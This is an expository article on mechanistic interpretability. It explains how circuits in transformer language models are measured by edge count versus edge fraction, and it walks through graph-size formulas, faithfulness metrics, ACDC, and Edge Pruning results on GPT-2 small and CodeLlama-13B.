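# Absolute and fractional size of circuits in multi-billion-parameter language models

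## What a circuit is and the two ways to state its size

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by taking its internal computation apart. Researchers studying language models often pick one narrow behaviour at a time, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, and look for the part of the model that is enough to produce it. They call that part a circuit. A circuit consists of connections between the model's components, and its size can be stated as the number of connections it keeps or as a share of all the model's connections. Within one model, either figure can be calculated from the other. Because a large model has so many more connections in total, its circuit can have more connections than a small model's circuit but make up a smaller share of the model.

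### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers made up of attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. Each component computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

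Since components only ever add to the stream, what any of them reads is the original input plus everything that earlier components wrote. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1))

where y_0 is the embedded input, f_i is the component's own computation and the sum runs over the outputs upstream of it. Every term in the bracket is a separate connection, and a researcher can alter one of them while leaving the rest alone. This turns the model into a computational graph. The nodes are the components, together with the input and the final output, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. Edges therefore skip layers freely: a head in the first layer has an edge to everything downstream. Many studies also give each head three separate inputs,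 the query and key (which settle where the head looks) and the value (which settles what it carries), and count an edge into each.

The usual test model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in its graph in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) uses a different software library, which gives 32,477. Such differences come from counting conventions and are too small to affect any comparison between models.

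### Patching a single edge

The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

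To find out whether a given edge takes part, researchers use activation patching, which needs three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt above and record its logits.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to", and save the output of every component. With Sally as the giver, nothing singles out John or Mary, and the model finds the two about equally likely.
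3. Run the clean prompt again, but on the one edge under test, deliver the sender's saved output from the corrupted run. Every other component that reads the same sender still gets the normal version, and the model recomputes everything downstream.

If the logits hardly move, the edge carried nothing that distinguishes the two prompts. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, it did.

The corrupted prompt largely determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences above call for a person's name, so a head that only detects "a name comes next" behaves the same in both runs, and patching its edges changes nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of this sentence, each of which picks out a different property, such as the value of the names or their position. Setting the activation to zero instead would also destroy the "a name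 comes next" signal, so the circuit would have to include the components that produce it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concludes that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the method of replacement is part of the task. A circuit's size therefore depends on that method too.

### Circuits and their faithfulness

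A circuit is a subset of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task when all the other edges carry corrupted activations. Hanna and colleagues make this precise by giving each edge e a switch i_e, equal to 1 inside the circuit and 0 outside. A component then receives, summed over its incoming edges,

i_e · z + (1 − i_e) · z′

where z is the sender's output in the current run and z′ its output on the corrupted prompt. With every switch at 1 this is the full model on the clean prompt. With every switch at 0 it is the full model on the corrupted one.

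Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's, and the studies in this field measure it in four main ways.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, P, with the circuit's, Q. It is the sum of P · log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the full model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit gives each of the two names a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.69.

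The recovered share of the logit difference depends only on the logits of the two candidate answers. Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the circuit, b the same difference in the full model on the clean prompt, and b′ the difference in the full model on the corrupted prompt. The recovered share is (m − b′)/(b − b′), so it is 0 when the circuit does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt and 1 when it matches the full model on the clean prompt.

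Task accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. Exact match is the percentage on which it gives the same answer as the full model, right or wrong.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hand-found indirect-object circuit edge by edge and measured a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model. If b′ is taken as zero, the recovered share is 79%, which seems close to the full model, but the KL divergence of 0.44 suggests a looser match.

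The metrics disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Accuracy measures how well a circuit does the task, while exact match measures how often it gives the same answer as the model, mistakes included. If the model and the circuit each get 80 out of 100 prompts right but fail on different ones, their accuracy is equal, but exact match can be as low as 60%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores the two aims separately. Logit difference fits neither aim exactly. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out can show a larger logit difference than the whole model, which puts the recovered share above 100%. KL divergence penalises departures from the model in both directions, but it also picks up changes in tokens unrelated to the task.

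Accuracy is also limited because it changes only when the top answer changes. A circuit in which Mary's lead has fallen from 4 logits to 0.1 still gets a perfect accuracy score. The recovered share can be too sensitive when researchers compute it prompt by prompt, because a small denominator can inflate it without limit. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a related case in which a normalised error of 0.267 at 31 edges rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. The paper attributes the jump to the normalisation, not to a collapse in the circuit's output.

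Such cases are not rare. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same discovery method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence behaved worse. On most tasks, the paper judged behaviour by agreement with the full model's answers. A circuit size reported at "equal faithfulness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure of faithfulness was held equal.

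Some evaluations test a larger circuit than the one reported, because they keep every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this test with one that keeps only the selected edges, using circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

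### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts with the full graph and a threshold τ, and works backwards from the output to the input. At each component, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time, in addition to those it has already removed, and measures the KL divergence from the full model. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence by less than τ, ACDC removes it permanently; otherwise, ACDC restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

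The threshold largely fixes the size, and the choice of metric shifts it again. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model, made of attention heads only, whose task was to pick the right variable name in a Python docstring. They set the results beside circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
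| By hand, all connections among the chosen heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| By hand, selected edges only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

This table does not establish a single size for the docstring circuit. The 258-edge circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model, but its output still diverges from the full model's. The 34-edge circuit, on average, gives a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

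ACDC is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible circuit either. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the usual heads fail. If either of two heads can supply an answer, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other can replace it, and then has to keep the second. The order of testing can therefore determine which edges remain. Numerical noise matters less at the circuit sizes discussed in later sections. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* found that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of single-edge scores on the indirect-object task were negative or more than 10% off, but the top 1,000 edges were still the right ones.

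The serious limit on ACDC is computing time. It needs a separate pass through the model, over the whole set of prompts, for every edge it tests. A bigger model has more edges and each pass takes longer, so the two increases multiply. With 200 example prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues measured 18,783 seconds for ACDC on GPT-2 small, a little over five hours on one H100 processor. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, has 13 billion parameters, about 110 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 3,872,820 edges, about 119 times as many. Multiplying the GPT-2 small time by both ratios gives nearly eight years for the same search on that one processor. The methods that have reached models of this size therefore estimate the effect of all edges together, or learn by gradient descent which ones to keep, instead of testing edges one at a time.

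### Edge count, edge fraction and sparsity

The edge count, |C|, is the number of edges in the circuit. The edge fraction is |C|/|G|, where |G| is the number of edges in the whole graph. Sparsity is 1 − |C|/|G|, so a circuit with 99.97% sparsity keeps 0.03% of the edges. In the docstring model, a circuit with 98 of the 1,377 edges has an edge fraction of 7.1% and a sparsity of 92.9%.

A circuit's fractional size depends on what is counted. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified are 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues also describe the same circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. In Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version, the circuit contains about 3% of the edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that when a method selects whole components, the MIB benchmark counts all of their outgoing edges, which at least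 puts every method on one scale.

Researchers use both measures when they design experiments. Hanna and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits with fixed numbers of edges, from 30 to 1,000, and up to 2,000 where necessary. Mueller and colleagues score circuits at fixed fractions of a model's edges. The smallest fraction, 0.1%, allows 32 edges in GPT-2 small and would allow nearly 3,900 in CodeLlama-13B.

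Two circuits with the same number of edges can make up very different fractions of their models' graphs. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating logical expressions, which is 0.03% of the model's graph. The hand-found indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, as Conmy and colleagues rebuilt it, also has 1,041 edges, but they are about 3% of that model's graph. The match is a coincidence, since the tasks and methods differ. By edge fraction, the first circuit is more than a hundred times smaller than the second, although tracing either one would mean following the same number of connections.

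## How the number of possible edges grows with the model

The number of possible edges, which is the denominator of an edge fraction, depends only on the model's architecture, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model or choosing a task. It grows roughly with the square of the number of attention heads.

### Counting the edges

Suppose a model has L layers, numbered from 0 to L − 1, and H heads in each layer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes which components read from which in the standard graph. A head reads from every head and MLP block in earlier layers. An MLP block reads from the same components and from the heads in its own layer. The output reads from every head and MLP block. The heads, MLP blocks and output all read from the embedded input as well.

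Each earlier layer contributes H heads and one MLP block. With the embedding, a head in layer l therefore has

s_l = 1 + l(H + 1)

possible senders. Its query, key and value inputs can each draw on all of these senders separately, so the H heads of the layer receive 3H · s_l edges. The MLP block receives s_l edges from below and H more from the heads beside it. Summing over the layers and adding the edges into the output gives the size of the graph:

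|G| = Σ [3H · s_l + s_l + H] + 1 + L(H + 1), for l from 0 to L − 1

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The number of senders rises by 13 per layer, from 1 in the first layer to 144 in the last, and adds up to 870 over all layers. The heads receive 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks receive 870 + 144 = 1,014, and the output receives 157. The total is 32,491, the same figure that Hanna and colleagues published.

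*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gets the same total by counting each type of edge separately. In GPT-2 small, 28,512 edges run from one head to another, 3,744 connect a head with an MLP block or the embedding, 78 run among the MLP blocks and the embedding, and 157 enter the output. Edges between heads make up 88% of the total. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, they make up 97%.

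This dominance leads to a simple approximation. The model has LH heads, which can form (LH)² ordered pairs. In about half of these pairs the sender sits in an earlier layer than the receiver, and each such pair has three edges, one each for query, key and value. Half of three is 1.5, so

|G| ≈ 1.5 (LH)²

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges by the full formula | 1.5 (LH)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
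| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 31,104 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 16 | 32 | 386,713 | 393,216 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 | 1,572,864 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 2,235,025 | 2,160,000 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 13 billion | 40 | 40 | 3,877,661 | 3,840,000 |

The approximation stays within 5% of the full formula for all five models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the full formula gives 386,713 edges, the same total that Wu and Barez (2026) report in *Query Circuits*. They look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, and on multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test they report useful circuits of about 5,000 edges. That is 1.3% of the possible edges in Llama-3.2-1B. The same number would be 15% in GPT-2 small and 0.13% in CodeLlama-13B.

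Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer gives a model four times as many heads and about sixteen times as many edges. A high sparsity figure is therefore easier to reach in a large model. CodeLlama-13B has 1,640 heads and MLP blocks. A subgraph with one outgoing edge from each would involve the entire model but contain only 0.04% of the edges, a sparsity of 99.96%. The same construction in GPT-2 small would keep 156 edges, or 0.48%. A sparsity of 99.96% in a large model therefore does not by itself show that the computation is confined to a few components.

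A circuit that uses 10% of a model's components can contain at most about 1% of the model's possible edges, because the components at both ends of an edge must be in that 10%. An edge fraction from one paper is therefore not directly comparable with a component fraction from another.

### Why parameters are a poor guide

GPT-2 XL has 40% more edges than Llama-3-8B, although Llama-3-8B has more than five times as many parameters. This is possible because most of a model's parameters are inside its components, which the graph does not break down further. For example, an MLP block is one node whether it has three thousand neurons or fourteen thousand.

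A rough calculation shows what the ratio depends on. Let d be the length of the residual-stream vector. A GPT-style layer has about 12d² weights, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the MLP block, so the model has about 12Ld² in total. Each head works with vectors of length w, and usually H = d/w. Substituting this into the approximation for the graph gives 1.5L²d²/w² edges. Dividing by 12Ld² leaves

edges per parameter ≈ L / (8w²)

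The number of edges per parameter rises with model depth and falls sharply with head width. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and heads of width 64, while Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and heads of width 128. By the estimate, GPT-2 XL should have six times as many edges per parameter as Llama-3-8B. The true ratio is a little over seven, partly because Llama's MLP blocks and vocabulary are larger than assumed in the estimate.

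The number of edges can therefore grow faster or slower than the number of parameters, depending on which models are compared. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests a gradient-based discovery method on GPT-2 small, medium and XL. From GPT-2 small to XL, the number of parameters grows 13-fold and the number of edges 69-fold. From GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, the number of parameters grows 68-fold and the number of edges 49-fold.

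The Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind, include a more extreme case. Bayat Makou and colleagues list 80,581 edges for both Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b. Both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and the larger model differs only in having longer vectors. Pythia-1b has a parameter count between theirs, but it has 16 layers of 8 heads, and its graph has 10,009 edges. A circuit of 1,000 edges would be 1.2% of the graph in Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b, but 10% in Pythia-1b.

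### How counting conventions change the total

The formula assumes one convention, and not every study follows it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that many equivalent graphs can represent the same model, including one with a node for every addition and multiplication. Some differences between published graphs are harmless, but others change the edge fraction several-fold.

Edge counts often differ in whether they treat a head's query, key and value as one input or three. The Pythia totals above treat them as one, which gives Pythia-70m, with 6 layers of 8 heads, 1,324 edges. Treating them as separate inputs gives 3,580 edges, or 2.7 times as many. Both totals are 48 lower than the general formula would give, because Pythia models run the heads and the MLP block of a layer in parallel, so none of the 48 heads has an edge to the MLP block in its own layer.

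Merging also changes the circuit's own edge count, by an amount that depends on the circuit. Suppose a circuit in Pythia-70m has 100 merged edges, all into heads, which is 7.6% of the graph. If only one of the three inputs matters for each edge, the circuit still has 100 edges after the split, which is now 2.8% of the graph. If all three matter for every edge, it has 300 edges, or 8.4%. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires running the discovery method again.

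Bhaskar and colleagues give two edge counts for CodeLlama-13B. Their text has 3.88 million, which agrees with the formula's 3,877,661, but their table of results has 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 is exactly the number of edges that leave the embedding: three to each of the 1,600 heads, one to each of the 40 MLP blocks and one to the output. The GPT-2 scripts in the accompanying code, Princeton NLP's *Edge Pruning For Circuit Discovery*, let users prevent embedding edges from being removed. A similar setting for CodeLlama would explain the lower count in the table.

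The 4,841 embedding edges make up 0.12% of the graph, so counting them hardly changes the denominator, but it could greatly change the size of the circuit. If these edges stayed switched on during the search but were not counted, a circuit listed at 1,041 edges in fact used 5,882.

Conmy and colleagues' graph also includes edges within each attention head. They draw each head as four nodes, for query, key, value and output, with an edge from each of the first three to the output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these placeholder edges and leaves them out. Princeton NLP's code never prunes them, because cutting one has the same effect as cutting every edge into the query, key or value node it starts from. Including them would add three edges per head, which is 432 in GPT-2 small, or 1.3% of the total.

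Many recent models also share keys and values between heads to save memory, a design called grouped-query attention. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Wu and Barez counted 386,713 edges by treating every head as if it had its own set. Counting each shared input once would reduce the total to 195,865, about half.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses a request, and it gives 8,790 edges for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its graph appears to count shared inputs once and cover only the last 11 of the model's 26 layers, presumably those downstream of the added vector, since the formula then gives exactly 8,790. The smallest circuit that the paper counts as faithful in this model has 900 edges, or 10.2% of the total. Over all 26 layers, the same way of counting would give 50,610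 edges, and the circuit would be 1.8% of them. Restricting the graph makes sense for this experiment because a vector added halfway up the model cannot affect the layers below it, but comparing the 10.2% with a whole-model figure from another paper would make it seem that steering needs an unusually dense circuit.

Finer units enlarge the graph much more. The standard graph gives a component one node for the whole prompt, so an edge is in the circuit at every token position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every position. On one set of indirect-object prompts, the graph then averages about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, which are 18 and 16 times the totals in the standard graph. The number of edges now depends on the length of the prompt as well as on the model. For Llama-3-8B, it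 rises to 33.8 million on one set of prompts built to test gender bias.

The number of possible edges grows further when single neurons are the nodes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, count 2.3 million connections between the two layers of neurons inside one MLP block of GPT-2, about 70 times the number of edges in the model's entire component graph. Because of this growth, they prune nodes instead of edges and measure circuit size in components and neurons.

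These choices matter most when comparing fractions from different papers. They matter less when comparing two models under one convention, because a change that multiplies both edge counts by a similar factor barely affects their ratio. From Pythia-70m to Pythia-1.4b, the number of possible edges grows 61-fold with merged inputs and 65-fold with separate ones. From GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, it grows 49-fold in the standard graph and 43-fold in the graph with token positions.

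### The growth exponent

Since the graph grows so quickly, the useful question about circuits is how quickly they grow by comparison. One way to express this is to suppose that the edge count follows a power of the graph's size:

|C| = k · |G|^a

Here k is a constant for a given task and discovery method, and a is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by |G| gives the edge fraction, k · |G|^(a − 1). If a researcher has circuits C₁ and C₂ from two models with graphs G₁ and G₂, at equal faithfulness, then

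a = log(|C₂| / |C₁|) / log(|G₂| / |G₁|)

A circuit's edge count is the number of components in the circuit multiplied by the average number of edges each one receives within it.

If both numbers stay the same as models grow, the edge count also stays the same, and a = 0. This would happen if a task required a fixed procedure and every model carried it out with the same number of parts.

If the same share of components takes part in the task in every model, and each receives a fixed number of edges, the number of edges in the circuit is proportional to the number of components. The number of components grows roughly as the square root of the number of edges in the graph, so a is about 1/2. A larger model would then use more components for the task, with the same number of edges into each.

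If larger models use the same share of their components in a circuit, and each of these components reads from the same share of the others, then both the number of components in the circuit and the number each one reads from grow with the model. The edge fraction stays constant, and a = 1.

A hypothetical circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small has 3.1% of the graph's edges. The table below shows how large it would be in a model with the layers and heads of CodeLlama-13B, in each of these cases and for an exponent of 0.9.

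| Case | a | Edges in the larger model | Edge fraction in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant edge count | 0 | 1,000 | 0.026% |
| Constant number of edges per component | about 1/2 | about 10,500 | 0.27% |
| Growth slightly slower than the graph's | 0.9 | about 74,000 | 1.9% |
| Constant edge fraction | 1 | about 119,000 | 3.1% |

If the exponent a is between 0 and 1, the larger model's circuit has more edges but makes up a smaller fraction of the possible edges. At a = 0.9, a paper could truthfully report that the circuit is sparser in the larger model, even though it has 74 times as many edges to trace. The fraction would also fall if the circuit had not grown at all, so a falling fraction shows only that a is below 1.

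That is a weak finding. If the same share of components took part, each would have to use more than ten times as many incoming edges in CodeLlama-13B as in GPT-2 small to keep the fraction constant. A much smaller increase could still make a circuit much harder to read. Whether circuits stay simple depends on whether a is close to 0, which can't be determined without the edge counts.

The exponent relates circuit size to graph size, so it cannot describe a difference between Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b. Their graphs are equally large, which makes the denominator of the formula log 1, or zero. From Pythia-410m to Pythia-1b, the graph shrinks although the number of parameters more than doubles, so a circuit with the same number of edges in both models would be a larger fraction of the graph in Pythia-1b.

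An estimate of a from two models also depends on the accuracy of both circuit sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down from the chosen value changed the size of their circuits by a factor of about two to three. If one circuit size is off by a factor of two, the resulting error in a is smaller when the two models' graphs differ more in size. The error is about 0.14 for GPT-2 small and CodeLlama-13B, about 0.17 for Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b, and about 2 for Llama-3-8B and GPT-2 XL. That last error is twice the difference in a between a constant edge count and a constant edge fraction.

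## Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B: one large model in detail

To estimate a growth exponent, a researcher needs circuits from two models of different sizes, preferably found with the same method. Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning in 2024 and applied it to GPT-2 small and to CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has about 119 times as many edges. The circuits they found in CodeLlama-13B have more edges than those in GPT-2 small but make up a far smaller share of the graph. Weaknesses in the comparison could explain the increase in edge count, but the drop in share is too large for them to explain.

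### How Edge Pruning works

ACDC decides on one edge at a time, while Edge Pruning optimises the choice of all edges together. Among the circuits that reach a given sparsity, Edge Pruning searches for the one whose output has the lowest KL divergence from the full model's, averaged over the task's prompts. There are too many possible circuits to try them all, so Bhaskar and colleagues let an edge be partly in the circuit during the search, which allows gradient descent to adjust all the edges together in small steps. The model's weights stay fixed.

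Each edge has a mask, z, which works like the on/off switch that defines a circuit but can take any value between 0 and 1. At z = 0.3, the receiver gets 30% of the sender's clean signal and 70% of its corrupted one.

**The disentangled residual stream.** An ordinary transformer cannot apply such masks because its residual stream holds only a running sum of earlier outputs, so it cannot weaken one output for one receiver and leave it intact for another. Bhaskar and colleagues rewrote the model to keep a list of every earlier output and compute a separate weighted sum for each input of each component. With every mask at 1, the sums equal the ordinary stream and the model behaves as before. This takes more memory because the ordinary stream holds one vector per token, while the list grows to 157 vectors per token in GPT-2 small and 1,641 in CodeLlama-13B.

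**Hard-concrete masks.** The final circuit needs masks of exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values that can change smoothly. The hard-concrete distribution is a compromise between the two. Each edge has one learnable number, log α. At every step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

v = σ( (2/3) · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α )

z = 1.2v − 0.1, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

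The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Stretching that range slightly and then clipping the result back to between 0 and 1 makes exact zeros and ones possible. At log α = 0, the mask is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws, exactly 1 in another 3%, and in between in the rest. At log α = −5, it is exactly 0 in about 98% of draws, so gradient descent can switch an edge almost completely off by lowering log α.

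**The sparsity target.** If the method minimised only the KL divergence, it would have little reason to remove edges. Bhaskar and colleagues add a penalty, known as a Lagrangian term, that depends on the current sparsity s and a target t:

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

Training adjusts the masks to lower the total loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty grows for as long as sparsity is below the target. In the GPT-2 experiments, the target rose from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually ended with sparsity a little below the target, so the paper recommends setting the target above 1 (100% sparsity). No circuit can reach such a target, so the penalty keeps driving the removal of edges.

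With edge masks alone, the search often got stuck at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component its own node mask. They multiplied each edge's mask by the node mask of the component it comes from, so a single node mask can remove all of a component's outgoing edges.

At the end, Edge Pruning rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The share of masks it keeps equals the average mask value, so it looks for the threshold that rounds exactly that share up to 1. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher who wants a different circuit size can choose another threshold.

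The resulting edge count therefore depends on the target, the number of steps and the threshold, as well as on the model. Bhaskar and colleagues used edge targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B, so they pushed the larger model harder towards a small circuit.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The GPT-2 experiments cover three tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than, and gendered pronouns. Indirect object identification has two versions, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. In greater-than, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should prefer a later year. In gendered pronouns, it chooses "he" or "she" to fit a name. Edge Pruning did about as well as ACDC at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity on the single-template version and on pronouns. Its circuits were clearly more faithful than ACDC's on the 30-template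 version and on greater-than.

The paper's main size comparison uses the 30-template version. An Edge Pruning circuit at 98.8% sparsity matched an ACDC circuit at 96.8% sparsity in both faithfulness and task performance. The circuits have about 390 and 1,040 edges, respectively, out of 32,491 in the graph.

Comparing circuit sizes across models requires knowing how faithful each circuit is in absolute terms. Bhaskar and colleagues also timed the methods on the same task, using circuits at about 96.6% sparsity, or roughly 1,100 edges. With 200 prompts, ACDC's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92, worse than the 0.69 for an even guess between the two names, while Edge Pruning's had 0.25. If the ACDC circuit at 96.8% sparsity was no better than the one in the timing test, then the 390-edge circuit only matched a poor circuit, and closely reproducing GPT-2's behaviour takes far more than 390 edges.

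The same test shows why Edge Pruning could be used on a bigger model. Doubling the prompts from 200 to 400 roughly doubled ACDC's running time, to 40,759 seconds. Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of gradient steps, so its time rose only from 2,756 seconds with 200 prompts to 3,042 with 100,000, and its divergence fell to 0.20. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every edge from gradients, took only 21 seconds for 200 prompts but had a divergence of 3.47.

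Two further checks tested whether Edge Pruning selects the right edges. The first used Tracr, which compiles a short program into a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered the circuit exactly for two programs, which reverse a list and track the proportion of a given letter. These transformers have only two and three layers, so the result is weak evidence about a search through millions of edges. In the second check, Bhaskar and colleagues took four GPT-2 circuits of about 400 to 1,160 edges and removed each edge twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, almost in proportion. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, possibly because the full model has backup components that the circuit lacks.

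The choice of edges is less stable than their number. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search with 12 random starting points on three tasks. The runs ended at nearly the same sparsity and faithfulness, but the overlap between pairs of circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either) was generally only 0.5 to 0.7. Two indirect-object circuits of about 810 edges, the size this experiment aimed for, would share between 540 and 670 edges.

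The training objective affects both the size of the circuits and how much they overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reran Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task with two different losses. With the original KL loss, the circuits averaged 499 edges and 97.0% accuracy, and the lowest overlap between any two was 0.34. With a loss that rewards only the correct answer, they averaged 320 edges and 98.7% accuracy, and the lowest overlap was 0.064. The KL loss also rewards keeping edges that affect the rest of the output. On the docstring task, the same change of loss reduced the average from about 3,430 edges to 1,750.

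This instability also occurs outside Edge Pruning. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings of a circuit search at once and collected 330 circuits in GPT-2 small. Of the 464 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### The CodeLlama-13B experiment

Bhaskar and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B to study whether the model relies on the same internal mechanism when it is told what to do (instruction prompting) as when it is shown a few solved examples (few-shot prompting).

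The task, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", comes from BBH, a benchmark of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. The original set has only 250 expressions, so Bhaskar and colleagues generated 3,840 new ones for the search, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing. Each has three to six truth values, nested at most three deep, with no more than two consecutive "nots". The prompt includes three solved examples.

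Each search took 6,000 steps with one prompt per step and ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, or 1,120 processor-hours. That is a lot of computation for one circuit, but it is about one-sixtieth of the eight years on a single processor that ACDC would need by the earlier estimate. Bhaskar and colleagues report one circuit for each type of prompt, and they also tested the edges that the two circuits share.

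| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction prompt | Accuracy, few-shot prompt | Exact match, instruction prompt | Exact match, few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

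The instruction circuit has 0.027% of the full model's edges and comes within 2.75 percentage points of its accuracy on the prompts the circuit was built for. The few-shot circuit has 0.038% of the edges and comes within 2 points on the prompts it was built for.

The instruction circuit does less well on exact match, giving a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts. If every answer is either "True" or "False", the figures imply that only the model is right on about 6.4% of prompts and only the circuit is right on about 3.6%. In that case, random guessing would match the model half the time, so 90% is four fifths of the way from chance to full agreement.

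Small differences in the table may be noise. All the percentages are multiples of 0.25, which suggests the evaluation used 400 expressions rather than the full test set of 3,070. If so, the margin of error is about 4 points for an accuracy near 80% and about 3 points for an exact match near 90%.

#### Do the two prompts use the same circuit?

The two circuits share 653 edges, which make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit and 44.6% of the few-shot circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would be expected to share fewer than one edge. Edge Pruning does not always find overlap between circuits. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applied a modified version to a small GPT-2-style time-series model whose graph has 32,936 edges, and the circuits for two successive predictions had no edges in common.

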